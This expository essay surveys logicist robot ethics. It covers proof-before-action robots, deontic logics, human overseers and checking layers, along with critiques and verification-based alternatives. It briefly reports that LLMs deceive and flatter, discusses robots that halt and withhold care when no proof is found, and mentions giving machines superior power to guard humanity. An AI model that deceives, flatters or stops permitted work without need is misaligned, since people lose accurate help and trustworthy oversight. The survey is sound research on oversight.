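# Objections to robot ethics based on machine-checked proofs

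## How a robot can be made to act only on proofs

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to keep the behavior of machines within ethical limits. Logicists in this field hold that intelligent or ethical behavior should come from explicit reasoning in a formal logic, a symbolic language with exact rules for what follows from what. In a logicist proposal from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) argued that a robot should perform an action only if a proof shows the action to be ethically permissible. The proof must be in a deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition, and people choose which deontic logic to use.

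The three researchers wanted to know how people could be sure in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would follow the rules its overseers had chosen. Bill Joy, the cofounder of Sun Microsystems, had published a widely read pessimistic answer in 2000, which the Rensselaer paper sums up as "We can't!" The paper proposes that before the robot acts, a computer must prove from an ethical code written in logic that the action is permissible. If the computer can't determine whether the action is permissible, the robot waits and people decide.

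### Formulas, axioms and proofs

A formula is a sentence written in symbols so that a machine can process it by its form alone. The simplest formal language uses letters for whole sentences and joins them with connectives: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and → for "if … then". If p stands for "the patient is in pain" and q for "the robot calls a nurse", then p → q means "if the patient is in pain, the robot calls a nurse".

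Letters of this kind cannot show what a sentence is about, so logicians use predicates, which are symbols for properties and relations. Patient(x) is true if x is a patient, and Loves(x, y) is true if x loves y. Two more symbols, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"), allow general statements such as ∀x (Patient(x) → Human(x)), which means "every patient is human". The resulting language is first-order logic.

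Reasoning in it starts from axioms, formulas that one takes as given, and proceeds by rules of inference. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, allows one to pass from P and P → Q to Q. A proof, as Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, define it, is a sequence of formulas that ends with the desired conclusion and in which the rules yield each new formula from earlier ones. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small theorem about Tom and Mary, which in slightly shortened form goes like this:

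1. Loves(mary, tom). This is an axiom.
2. ∀x ∀y (Loves(x, y) → Loves(y, x)). This is an axiom too: love is always returned.
3. Loves(mary, tom) → Loves(tom, mary). This is line 2 with Mary for x and Tom for y.
4. Loves(tom, mary). Modus ponens yields this from lines 1 and 3.

The proof is valid even though line 2 is false for many couples, so its conclusion is only as trustworthy as its axioms.

Logicians write Φ ⊢ P when P can be proved from the set of formulas Φ. One can show that no proof exists by describing a counter-model, a situation in which everything in Φ is true and P is false. Without line 2, a situation in which Mary loves Tom but he doesn't love her is a counter-model to line 4.

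Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker takes a finished proof and confirms that each step follows the rules. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, in their part of Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, describe this as little more than matching every inference against a permitted pattern. A theorem prover starts with only the axioms and the desired conclusion, and it must search for the steps in between. Many provers search by a method called resolution, whose output hardly anyone outside the field can read. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted human overseers to be able to follow the robot's reasoning and intervene in it, so they insisted on natural deduction, a style of proof close to the way mathematicians argue on paper.

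### From an ethical code to a permitted action

In the 2006 method, people first select an ethical code, the set of rules that will govern the robot. They may take it from any ethical theory. Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference among utilitarian, Kantian and divine-command codes, and they allow mixtures. A hospital, for example, might want utilitarian rules for the dosage of painkillers and strict prohibitions on mercy killing. The code also needs rules for the particular job, which classify specific medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.

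Specialists then translate the code into formulas. Even one sentence can take some work. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The paper suggests the following rendering, in which p ranges over states of affairs and ⊙(x, ¬p) means that x ought to see to it that p is not the case:

∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙(x, ¬p)))

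This already requires a more expressive logic than the paper's own example uses, because the formula generalizes over states of affairs as well as things.

A formal code alone cannot settle any practical question, so the method adds two more sets of formulas. One holds general truths about time, events, actions and agents that have no ethical content, for instance that if one moment is later than a second and the second later than a third, then the first is later than the third. The other describes the place where the robot works, down to the floor plan of the hospital. The robot's theory is the union of all three:

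formalized code ∪ general axioms ∪ local axioms ⊢ "action a is permissible"

Suppose a robot is about to give a drug to the person in bed 4. Its ethical code might contain the rule that giving a patient a prescribed medication is permissible. A general axiom might be that a prescription stays in force until someone cancels it. The local axioms would have to include that the person in bed 4 is a patient and that a doctor prescribed this drug this morning. If any of these axioms is missing, the proof fails, even though the ethical rule hasn't changed.

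Robots built this way are meant to take only permissible actions and to perform all the relevant actions that are obligatory for them, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". The second requirement is needed because a robot that never moved could fairly easily meet the first, but would be of no use to a patient.

When the automated reasoning cannot settle a case, the robot must suspend its behavior and consult its overseers, who use an interactive system to query theorem provers and reason about the answers. Bringsjord and colleagues call the approach "impotent" if people cannot formulate an ethical code for the robot. They recommend that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations in which ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in plain language.

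### Two ways of writing "ought"

The oldest part of the machinery is standard deontic logic, which adds a single symbol to ordinary logic. The formula ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. Prohibition is then ○¬P, and permission is ¬○¬P, the absence of a duty to the contrary. There are three axiom schemes:

- A1: every tautology, that is, every formula that is true by its logical form alone.
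- A2: ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). If it ought to be that P brings Q with it, and P ought to be, then Q ought to be.
- A3: ○P → ¬○¬P. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Besides modus ponens, there is a rule that derives ○P ("P is obligatory") from P. The rule applies only where P is already a theorem, so it makes logical truths obligatory but does not imply that whatever happens ought to happen.

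Standard deontic logic has no place for agents. ○P leaves open who is to bring P about, which is an awkward gap in a logic for controlling robots. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore turned to a logic that the philosopher John Horty had devised and that Murakami had supplied with axioms in 2004. It belongs to a family known as STIT, for "sees to it that", and it has two operators for each agent α:

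- Δ(α, P): α sees to it that P.
- ⊙(α, P): α ought to see to it that P.

The second does not mean "it ought to be the case that α sees to it that P". Deontic logicians had often equated the two, but Horty (2001) argued in *Agency and deontic logic* that this was a mistake.

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) illustrates its operators with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who are riding toward each other. Each can keep left or keep right, which gives four possible outcomes, and they collide if one keeps left and the other right. An agent sees to it that P if P holds in every outcome that the agent's choice leaves open. By keeping left, Jade sees to it that Jade is on the left, but not that there is no collision, since that also depends on Kai. An agent ought to see to it that P if P holds in every outcome that counts as best for that agent.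 Under British traffic law, the best outcomes for Jade are the two in which Jade keeps left, and in one of those Kai keeps right and they crash. So in this logic, which ties obligations to what an agent can control, Jade has a duty to keep left but no duty to see to it that they do not collide.

### Two robots in an intensive care unit

The paper's worked example is set in a hospital in 2020, which was then fourteen years away, where two robots are on the night shift. R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should come off it gradually as H1's strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but has extreme pain that only a very costly drug can control.

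The example has two actions, both bad. The action *term* is ending H1's life support, without human authorization, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. The action *delay* is holding back H2's pain medication to save money for a hospital in financial trouble.

Four ethical codes are candidates. J is a harsh utilitarian code that applies to R1, and O is a code closer to common sense that applies to R2. J* and O* extend these two codes so that each covers both robots:

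- J → ⊙(R1, term). If J holds, R1 ought to end H1's life support.
- O → ⊙(R2, ¬delay). If O holds, R2 ought to see to it that the medication is not delayed.
- J* → J ∧ (J* → ⊙(R2, delay)). If J* holds, so does J, and R2 ought to delay the medication.
- O* → O ∧ (O* → ⊙(R1, ¬term)). If O* holds, so does O, and R1 ought to see to it that life support continues.

(The English gloss that the paper prints beside J* gives the duty to delay to R1. That is a slip, since the formula has R2, and H2 is R2's patient.)

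Four more formulas rank what can happen. Each has the form "if R1 sees to this and R2 sees to that, the outcome has such a mark". The first of them, for example, is (Δ(R1, term) ∧ Δ(R2, ¬delay)) → (−!). Together they amount to this table:

| R1 | R2 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the medication | +!! (best) |
| keeps life support on | delays the medication | − |
| ends life support | gives the medication | −! |
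| ends life support | delays the medication | −!! (worst) |

Bringsjord and colleagues chose these marks over numbers so as not to suggest that one must judge outcomes by adding up utility.

So far the formulas state what the robots ought to do and how good each outcome would be. Nothing yet connects duty with conduct. The link is an assumption that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations:

⊙(R, ⊙(R, P)) → Δ(R, P)

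The paper assumes that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. It explains the doubled "ought" as a more demanding kind of duty than the single one. But the two are equivalent in the semantics that Lyon and van Berkel give for Horty's logic. There, an agent ought to see to it that P just when P holds in all of that agent's best outcomes, and this condition does not vary from one outcome to another. So if the duty exists, it also exists in the best outcomes, which is what the doubled "ought" requires. Every obligation is therefore of the more demanding kind, and the paper is in effect assuming that R1 and R2 do whatever they ought to do.

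The overseers can now ask, for each code in turn, whether the best outcome follows from it. For O* the proof is short:

1. Suppose O*.
2. Then O holds, and ⊙(R1, ¬term).
3. From O it follows that ⊙(R2, ¬delay).
4. The robots meet their obligations, so Δ(R1, ¬term) and Δ(R2, ¬delay).
5. The ranking formula for that pair of actions yields +!!.

The other three codes fail, though for different reasons:

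| Code | What follows about the robots | Outcomes left open | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | −! or −!! | No |
| O | R2 gives the medication | +!! or −! | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support, R2 delays | −!! | No |
| O* | R1 keeps life support on, R2 gives the medication | +!! | Yes |

Nothing in O is objectionable, and the best outcome may well occur under it. But O has no rule about R1, so no one can prove from O that R1 won't kill H1. Requiring proof therefore reveals gaps in a code as well as bad rules. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that with O* in force "neither robot can perform a misdeed".

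That conclusion depends heavily on step 4, the premise that the robots are obedient. Engineers have to make this premise true by the way they build the robots, and the derivation does not test whether they have succeeded. The example is also narrower than the general method, because its queries compare whole codes before anyone puts a robot to work. No robot in the example checks at the bedside whether its next movement is permissible. Still, the example contains the prohibitions that such a robot would need, because ⊙(R1, ¬term) follows from O* in two steps.

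The group had written an implementation the year before in a proof system called Athena. According to Lyon and van Berkel, it could verify proofs in Horty's logic but had no search procedure guaranteed to stop. The 2006 paper points out that readers can repeat the reasoning in an ordinary first-order theorem prover by turning the deontic operators and the connectives into function symbols and adding a predicate T for "is a theorem".

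### What the deontic cognitive event calculus added

The logic of the hospital example cannot represent time or what anyone believes or intends, and many ethical principles depend on these things. For example, it matters whether a nurse who gave the wrong drug knew that it was wrong, and whether the nurse knew at the time or found out an hour later. Govindarajulu and colleagues therefore say that a logic for ethics must combine operators for several mental states and for obligation, attach a time to each, and include quantifiers for comparing actions by their consequences and a way to express an agent's beliefs about itself.

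The Rensselaer group's main tool for this is the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) presents it as a quantified modal logic, a logic with "for all" and "there exists" plus operators such as "knows", "believes" and "ought". The paper uses DCEC to formalize the doctrine, a principle about harmful side effects, and to simulate two trolley problems.

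The first-order core of DCEC is the event calculus, an established set of axioms about change. In it, events happen at moments and start or end *fluents*, which are states of the world that can hold at one time and not at another. "H1 is on life support" would be a fluent, and disconnecting the machine would be an event that ends that fluent.

The logic adds operators to this core. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ. The operators B (belief), D (desire), I (intention) and P (perception) follow the same pattern, and others cover communication and common knowledge. Since φ can be any formula, operators can be nested. For example, a formula can state that R1 believes that the doctor intends to stop the treatment.

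The obligation operator includes a condition. O(a, t, φ, ψ) means that at time t, if φ holds, agent a ought to do ψ. For example, φ might be that a human has ordered the action. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the conditional form blocks the standard list of contradictions that the unconditional "ought" of standard deontic logic produces. The best known of these concerns duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty.

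A small murder case in the same paper shows why "knows" needs its own operator. An agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, and Moe owns the knife, but the agent does not know that Moe is the killer. If K were an ordinary predicate, first-order logic would allow "Moe" to replace "the owner of the knife". It would follow that the agent knows that Moe is the killer, so three true premises would produce a contradiction. The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by replacing each formula of the form "a knows that …" with a single letter, so that nothing inside the formula can be changed, and then passing the result to a first-order prover. If that prover fails, ShadowProver applies the special rules for knowledge, belief and obligation to derive new formulas, and tries again.

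Those special rules supply much of the operators' meaning, because DCEC defines its operators by the inferences they allow and not by possible worlds. Under the rules, an agent knows whatever it perceives and believes whatever it knows, and whatever it knows is true. Another rule turns duties into intentions. If an agent believes φ and correctly believes that it ought to do ψ if φ, it intends to do ψ. A version of the calculus in the lecture slides of Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, also has a rule that an agent that intends an action perceives that it happens. Together, the rules imply that perception in DCEC is never mistaken and that an agent performs any action it intends. The logic therefore includes the obedience that the hospital example had to assume in a separate formula.

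Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, lay out four steps for getting from the calculus to a working machine. People choose an ethical theory, and a theorem prover automates the reasoning from it. Engineers then build that reasoning into the robot's operating system, below the level where other software could bypass it, and install the whole system in a physical robot. The robot must turn its percepts into formulas before it can reason from them. The reasoning yields an action that is also a formula, which further software must translate into motor commands.

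Critics have raised four objections. First, predicates such as Patient(x) are either true or false, but the sensors and classifiers that supply them make mistakes. Second, finding a proof can take longer than the situation allows. Lyon and van Berkel, who write provers for such logics, concede that logical methods may not be the best choice when decisions must be made quickly. Third, researchers have so far demonstrated the method only in small scenarios, using formulas they wrote by hand. Fourth, a proof shows only that an action complies with the chosen axioms. The computer scientist Louise Dennis argues in Nallur and colleagues that faulty ethical knowledge can make a robot act wrongly even when its reasoning is correct.

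## The case for demanding a proof before a robot acts

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues demanded a proof for every meaningful action a robot takes. They argued that the need for a guarantee grows with the stakes, and they thought it unwise to put a robot with the power to end a life into intensive care without such a guarantee. They gave three reasons for thinking logic is the right tool.

One argument for demanding a proof is that ethicists already reason from declarative sentences. From Aristotle to Kant to G. E. Moore, they have stated theories and dilemmas in such sentences and drawn conclusions from them, as any bioethics textbook shows. Utilitarians attach numbers to outcomes, but the claim that someone ought to bring about the best outcome is still a sentence, and people defend it with arguments. In 2021 Bringsjord and colleagues argued more generally that whether an act is obligatory,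 permissible or forbidden depends on which propositions hold, so formal logic is a promising way to capture ethics systematically.

This is a good reason to use logic to get from an agreed description of a case to a verdict. It is a weaker reason to use logic to produce the description. A textbook case can begin with "the patient is competent and refuses treatment", but a robot would have to find out whether that was true.

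Another reason to demand a proof is logic's record in computing. Computer science grew out of logic, and the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence still give logic a great deal of space. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later pointed to software verification and formal physics, where researchers routinely overcome the difficulties of reasoning in expressive logics. In software verification, however, the proof is about a program, which engineers can write down completely, as nobody can with a hospital ward. The record is therefore better evidence for the reliability of the robot's reasoning software than for the accuracy of its picture of the ward.

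### Proof against testing

The remaining reason is trust. Bringsjord and colleagues see only two ways to establish that software deserves it. In the inductive approach, people test the software and trust it once it has done well on case after case. In the deductive approach, they look for a proof that the software will behave as expected, and trust it if they find one. Inductive reasoning is unreliable in the sense that all its premises can be true and its conclusion false, so software can pass every past trial and still fail the next. In slides for a talk the same year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), Bringsjord is blunter about enumerative induction, which is generalizing from observed cases: "Enumerative induction will get us killed."

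The argument matters in practice wherever failures must be very rare. Suppose testers try a robot on 3,000 independent cases, typical of the conditions in which it will work, and it makes no mistakes. They can be about 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, because a robot that failed at that rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing every test (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a robot that fails once in 1,000 cases and makes 500 decisions a day makes a mistake every two days on average. To show with the same confidence that the robot fails in fewer than one case in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a mistake, whereas a proof about a program can cover every possible input at once.

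How much of the robot's conduct would such a proof cover? Take the robot that is about to give a drug to the person in bed 4. Even if the ethical code is a good one, the proof of permission leads to permissible conduct only if all of the following are true:

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Every step of the proof follows the rules of the logic. | The program |
| The control software blocks any action that lacks a proof. | The program |
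| The person in bed 4 is the one for whom the doctor prescribed the drug. | The world |
| The syringe contains that drug. | The world |
| The motor command for "give the drug" delivers the right dose. | The world |

Engineers can in principle prove the two premises about the program, since software has an exact definition. They can't prove the other three from the program's text, because people learn whether those are true by observation. A nurse, for example, trusts the label on a syringe because labels have been right before, but that doesn't entail that the next label will be right. The argument against testing is thus sound for the program, but the robot's local axioms depend on the same inductive reasoning that Bringsjord and colleagues call unreliable.

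The argument also conflates two kinds of proof. It appeals to proofs that software will behave as expected, but the robot at the bedside produces a proof that one action is permissible. The bedside proof supports trust in the robot only if someone has also verified the software that checks proofs and blocks unproved actions. Bringsjord and colleagues recognize part of this need, since they require the overseers' reasoning system to have a formal syntax and semantics so that people can verify its code.

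A more modest version of the argument survives these points. The 2006 paper describes its objective as a method that "maximizes the probability" of certifiably ethical behavior, and by that measure good test results also count as evidence. A robot that reasons by proof from well-tested premises can still go wrong through a false premise, but not through a bad inference, which is a real advantage over a robot that people have only tested. The slides call logic "our only hope", but the paper is more careful. Its authors write that they see no other approach that would work, without claiming that none exists.

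### When the robot reaches no verdict

A robot that can prove neither that an action is permissible nor that it is forbidden must stop and consult its overseers. The overseers can use an interactive system such as Athena or Slate, both from the Rensselaer group, to query theorem provers and model finders, which are programs that look for a counter-model.

In his slides, Bringsjord justifies the human role by saying that "machines are such dim reasoners", a judgment about the machines of 2006. A second justification applies to any machine, because no program can correctly answer yes or no to every question of the form "does P follow from Φ?" in first-order logic. Even a much better prover therefore needs a fallback. The theorem doesn't show that people can answer the questions a prover can't. Bringsjord believes that human minds can do more than any computer program, but the safeguard doesn't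 depend on that belief, because overseers can often help by supplying a missing fact, such as that the doctor renewed the prescription an hour ago.

Stopping is safe only where waiting does no harm. In the paper's hospital example, if R2 cannot prove that giving H2 the pain medication is permissible and stops to consult, H2 goes without the drug while the overseers deliberate, and R2 has brought about the outcome that the code O was meant to prevent. A stopped robot also performs none of its obligatory actions, and Bringsjord and colleagues name no action that it should continue in the meantime. A designer could add one, such as keeping life support running, but would then have to prove that this default is permissible in every situation where the robot might stop.

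### Proofs that people can read

For the overseers' sake, the 2006 slides require that all proofs be expressible in "smooth English". Natural deduction suits this aim because one makes suppositions and later discharges them. The paper's example is a theorem that the Logic Theorist, an early reasoning program, proved in 1956: (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p). If p stands for "the patient is in pain" and q for "the robot calls a nurse", the proof runs as follows:

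1. Suppose that if the patient is in pain, the robot calls a nurse.
2. Suppose that the robot does not call a nurse.
3. Suppose, for contradiction, that the patient is in pain.
4. Then the robot calls a nurse, by lines 1 and 3. This contradicts line 2.
5. So the patient is not in pain.

A resolution prover would negate the whole theorem and break the result into three clauses, ¬p ∨ q, ¬q and p. It would combine the first and third to get q, then combine q with ¬q to get a contradiction. This is easy to follow with three clauses, but a proof with thousands no longer shows the suppositions that structured the argument.

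Readable proofs also help people check the premises about the world. A proof checker can find a bad step, but it can't detect a false axiom. A nurse who reads line 1 may know that the call button has been broken since Tuesday.

The group's practice fits this aim less well. Vampire, the first-order prover that Bringsjord and colleagues recommended in 2006, and SNARK, the prover inside ShadowProver, both search by resolution. Someone must then turn their output into an argument that people can follow. The *Publication List* of the Rensselaer group's RAIR Lab includes a 2022 conference paper by Giancola and Bringsjord titled "Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal Logic Proofs". Judging by that title, the English explanations that Bringsjord and colleagues promised in 2006 were still a research goal sixteen years later.

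### A whole agent or a checking layer

Engineers can use the logic in two ways. They can build the whole agent from it, so that the same reasoning chooses an action and justifies it. Or they can build the agent by other means, for example as a neural network, and add the logic as a layer that checks it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare this layer to a software verifier, which can check a program before or while it runs. The layer can work only if the underlying system exposes its intentions and prohibitions.

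Their simplest sketch of such a layer is for a STRIPS-style planner, a classic kind of program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Each action has preconditions and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. The layer can get the planner's intentions from the goal and the prohibitions from a ranking of actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory. To apply the doctrine of double effect, which rules out harm as a means to a good end, it must also distinguish means from side effects. In the sketch, one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of an action in the plan and a later action brings about the other effect.

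Suppose R1 plans to save the five people who need organs by ending H1's life support, removing H1's organs and transplanting them. H1's death is a precondition for removing the organs, and the later transplants save the five, so the layer would classify the death as a means and reject the plan. The rule is crude because it counts any precondition of an earlier action as a means, even one unrelated to the later effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this work preliminary.

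A checking layer lets engineers keep systems that already work well, but it offers a weaker guarantee than an agent built from logic. It can stop a forbidden action but can't make the underlying system propose an obligatory one, so a robot that never proposes giving H2 the drug would pass every check. A layer that also issued commands would fill this gap, but it would have to do much of the planning itself.

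It also matters where the safeguards sit. Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2021 that engineers can work quickly if they add safeguards above the operating system that restrict only "obviously" dangerous capabilities, but that the robot may then misbehave in ways nobody foresaw. In their view, only an "ethical substrate" inside the operating system, with which all of the robot's code must comply, can provide a guarantee.

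Not all of the group's designs demand a proof for every action. In the architecture that Bringsjord and Giancola describe in their 2019 slides, a fast, shallow layer first determines whether a situation calls for ethical deliberation. If it does, another layer looks for a similar past decision, and the system uses DCEC only if the comparison produces no confident answer. The system can therefore act without a proof if the first layer finds no need for deliberation or if a past case seems close enough. This departs from the 2006 standard and makes the guarantee depend on two judgments that nobody has proved correct.

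The agent being checked can also be a person. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose an AI that can lock a gun. In their first simulation, the AI proves that an attacker's shot is forbidden because it would deprive an innocent person of any chance to pursue their goals. It cannot prove that the doctrine of double effect overrides this prohibition, so it locks the gun. In the second, it finds that the doctrine does override the prohibition, and it allows an attacker to be shot to save four police officers.

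### How confident the group has been

The published version of the 2006 paper states, "We've successfully implemented and demonstrated this approach." Its authors nevertheless named three threats to their program. One was speed, and another was that the method offers nothing where people cannot formulate a code. They also worried about robots that work with people who neglect their duties, and they illustrated this with a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let s be "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t "Jones tells the patient that the surgery will take place":

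1. ○s. Jones ought to operate.
2. ○(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t. If Jones doesn't operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient so.
4. ¬s. Jones doesn't operate.

The situation described in lines 1 to 4 could easily arise in a hospital. But in standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 yield ○t by axiom A2, lines 3 and 4 yield ○¬t, and by axiom A3 the two cannot both hold. This is a severe danger for a robot that acts on proofs, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the robot could prove that every action is permissible. The group later addressed this problem with the conditional "ought" of DCEC.

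In 2017 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were "cautiously optimistic", noting that their formalization could not handle uncertainty and that they had said little about agents that learn. But in the 2021 paper on guns, Bringsjord and colleagues answered "confidently" that engineers could build the system they had in mind. They wrote that their program had reached "a higher degree of maturity" over the previous six years, citing formal versions of ethical theories, ShadowProver, and a planner called Spectra. They called their two simulations "confessedly simple".

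Their other paper of that year gives a more exact account of their progress. It applies the four steps from ethical theory to physical robot to a military case, in which an artificial adjudicator must decide whether soldiers may destroy a former hospital that could hold terrorists or civilians. Bringsjord and colleagues had chosen an ethical principle, but they had implemented only part of the reasoning in ShadowProver. They had also not finished building it into an operating system, although they thought this would take no new research. As a result, the physical robot was unfinished, and the maturity they claimed was in logics and provers.

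The paper on guns was also open to other methods. It said its authors would be "thrilled" if someone could combine machine learning with transparent ethical principles that people can verify. Large language models soon tested that openness. *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive "Reasoning" from LLMs* (Bringsjord 2023), a set of slides for a US intelligence research program, offered logic software as a way to find and correct the models' errors, which amounts to a checking layer. A year later, *On the Dark (Linguistic) Arts Practiced by Today's Large Language Models* (Bringsjord 2024) took a harder line. Its abstract accuses the models of deception, flattery and sophistry, and argues that science and engineering can prevent the resulting harm "only by abandoning, or at least moving beyond" such approaches. It concludes that foundation models, the large general-purpose networks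 on which developers build other systems, should not be the foundations of artificial intelligence.

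## The case for proving less, or for relying on other methods

Some critics think no method can deliver the guarantee the Rensselaer group wants. Brundage (2014) argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* that machine ethics may make ethical behavior more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the computational limits of artificial agents, and the complexity of the world. All three problems apply to a robot on a hospital ward. Ethicists may disagree about the right code, the prover may run out of time, and no set of local axioms covers everything that can happen to a patient.

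This argument does limited damage to the 2006 proposal, because the proposal aimed to maximize the probability of ethical behavior, and Brundage accepts that machine ethics can raise that probability. It counts against stronger promises, such as the guarantee by Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, in Nallur and colleagues, that the chosen code will remain in force even if cybercriminals attack the robot. Even with the code in force, the robot could mistake one patient for another and give the wrong drug.

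Brundage also argued that machine ethics would not ensure good social outcomes even if researchers solved all its technical problems. One reason to believe this is that people who want harmful machines can leave the ethics out. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu accept a version of this point, since they worry that unethical machines with more power or intelligence could destroy or overpower their robots. They tentatively propose giving ethical machines superior power and intelligence so that they can guard humanity. Any remaining mistake in the guardians' code or information would then be far more dangerous.

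### Proving what a robot tries to do

Engineers may be able to guarantee something about a robot's choices even if nobody can guarantee what happens in the world. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposes proving that a robot never deliberately chooses an option it believes will lead to a bad situation, rather than proving that no bad situation will occur.

Their method requires a robot with separate layers. Engineers test the hardware, such as motors and sensors, in real conditions, and study the control system, such as an autopilot, with mathematics and simulations. A *rational agent* sits above both. It is a program that makes the important decisions and has explicit reasons for them. It stores beliefs (information about the world, which may be wrong), goals, and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). Programmers also give it plans. For example,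 if the agent's goal is to eat and it believes that it has money but no food, one plan is to go to the shop, buy food, go home and eat.

Such an agent rarely uses exact sensor readings. It responds to simple alerts, for instance that a value has crossed a threshold, so engineers can explore all its possible decisions by model checking, which tests a property against every reachable state of a formal model of a system. The group's model checker, AJPF, runs the agent's program with every combination of incoming information and returns any run in which the property fails. The central requirement, slightly simplified, is:

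B(φ → ◊bad) → ¬I(φ)

Here B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends" and ◊ means "at some future moment". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

One example is a robot that searches for earthquake survivors. Fisher and colleagues verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The sensors may miss a survivor under the rubble, so the robot can satisfy this property and still leave someone behind. If engineers separately establish that the sensors and motors work correctly, they can combine the two results to conclude that the robot will find the survivor or that the area really is empty.

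Fisher and colleagues defend the narrower aim partly because nobody can have a precise model of the real world. They also compare robots with human pilots. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe, and they rarely look further into the pilot's intentions. But engineers can examine a rational agent's intentions in detail, so they can tell whether it caused a danger knowingly or through a false belief.

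That distinction matters for blame and for repairs, but it doesn't help a patient who has received the wrong drug. An agent with a broken sensor could pass all of these checks. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this by treating the accuracy of the agent's beliefs as a separate problem and leaving it to other methods. Their approach does have a large practical advantage over the 2006 proposal, because engineers do the verification before the robot starts work and the robot doesn't have to search for a proof at the bedside.

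### When every option breaks a rule

Fisher and colleagues also verified that an agent flying an unmanned aircraft follows three of the British Rules of the Air. One requires an aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on, but the other aircraft may keep approaching after the turn. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) designed an agent for such emergencies. It normally uses ordinary plans, which they assume are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air. If no ordinary plan applies, or if those it has tried have failed, the agent requests more options from a separate planner.

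The planner labels each option with the ethical concerns that it might violate. People have ranked these concerns in advance for each phase of flight. The agent compares options by the gravest concern at risk, and if there is a tie, it compares the less grave ones in order. In one case, an aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk (higher rank = graver) |
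|---|---|
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent chooses the road. The two other sites are worse because one endangers people and the other adds a concern of rank 3.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) model checked four properties for the head-on encounter. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. Together, the properties show that if the chosen plan violates some concern, every other plan the agent has not yet tried violates one at least as grave. They qualify the result by saying that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

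A mistake in the 2014 paper shows why such checks are useful. In a third case, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right toward a staff member, or continue toward an aircraft with people on board. In the text, a collision with that aircraft is the gravest concern, but the printed program gives it the lowest rank. The agent would follow those ranks and the paper's selection rule and continue straight ahead, and every step of its comparison would be correct. A property like those checked for the head-on encounter would expose the mistake, because it specifies the gravest concern separately from the numbers in the program.

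Model checking can't repair a ranking that leaves out something important. The agent's ranking leaves out how likely or severe a violation would be. If the aircraft on the runway could not turn left, the agent would choose to hit the member of staff for certain rather than accept a one-in-a-million risk of hitting the other aircraft. In 2013, Fisher and colleagues had already named probability as the main subject for future work.

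### Simulating the consequences first

The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine", which simulates each available action before the robot acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how it works and verifies a version of it. In the basic design, the engine scores the outcome for each person and robot, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If a human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot follows its usual preferences among safe actions. Otherwise, the engine permits only the actions that are least dangerous for the human, even if this means bumping into them.

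Winfield's team tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Some stood in for humans heading for a hole, and another tried to divert them. When there was one "human", the robot diverted it every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

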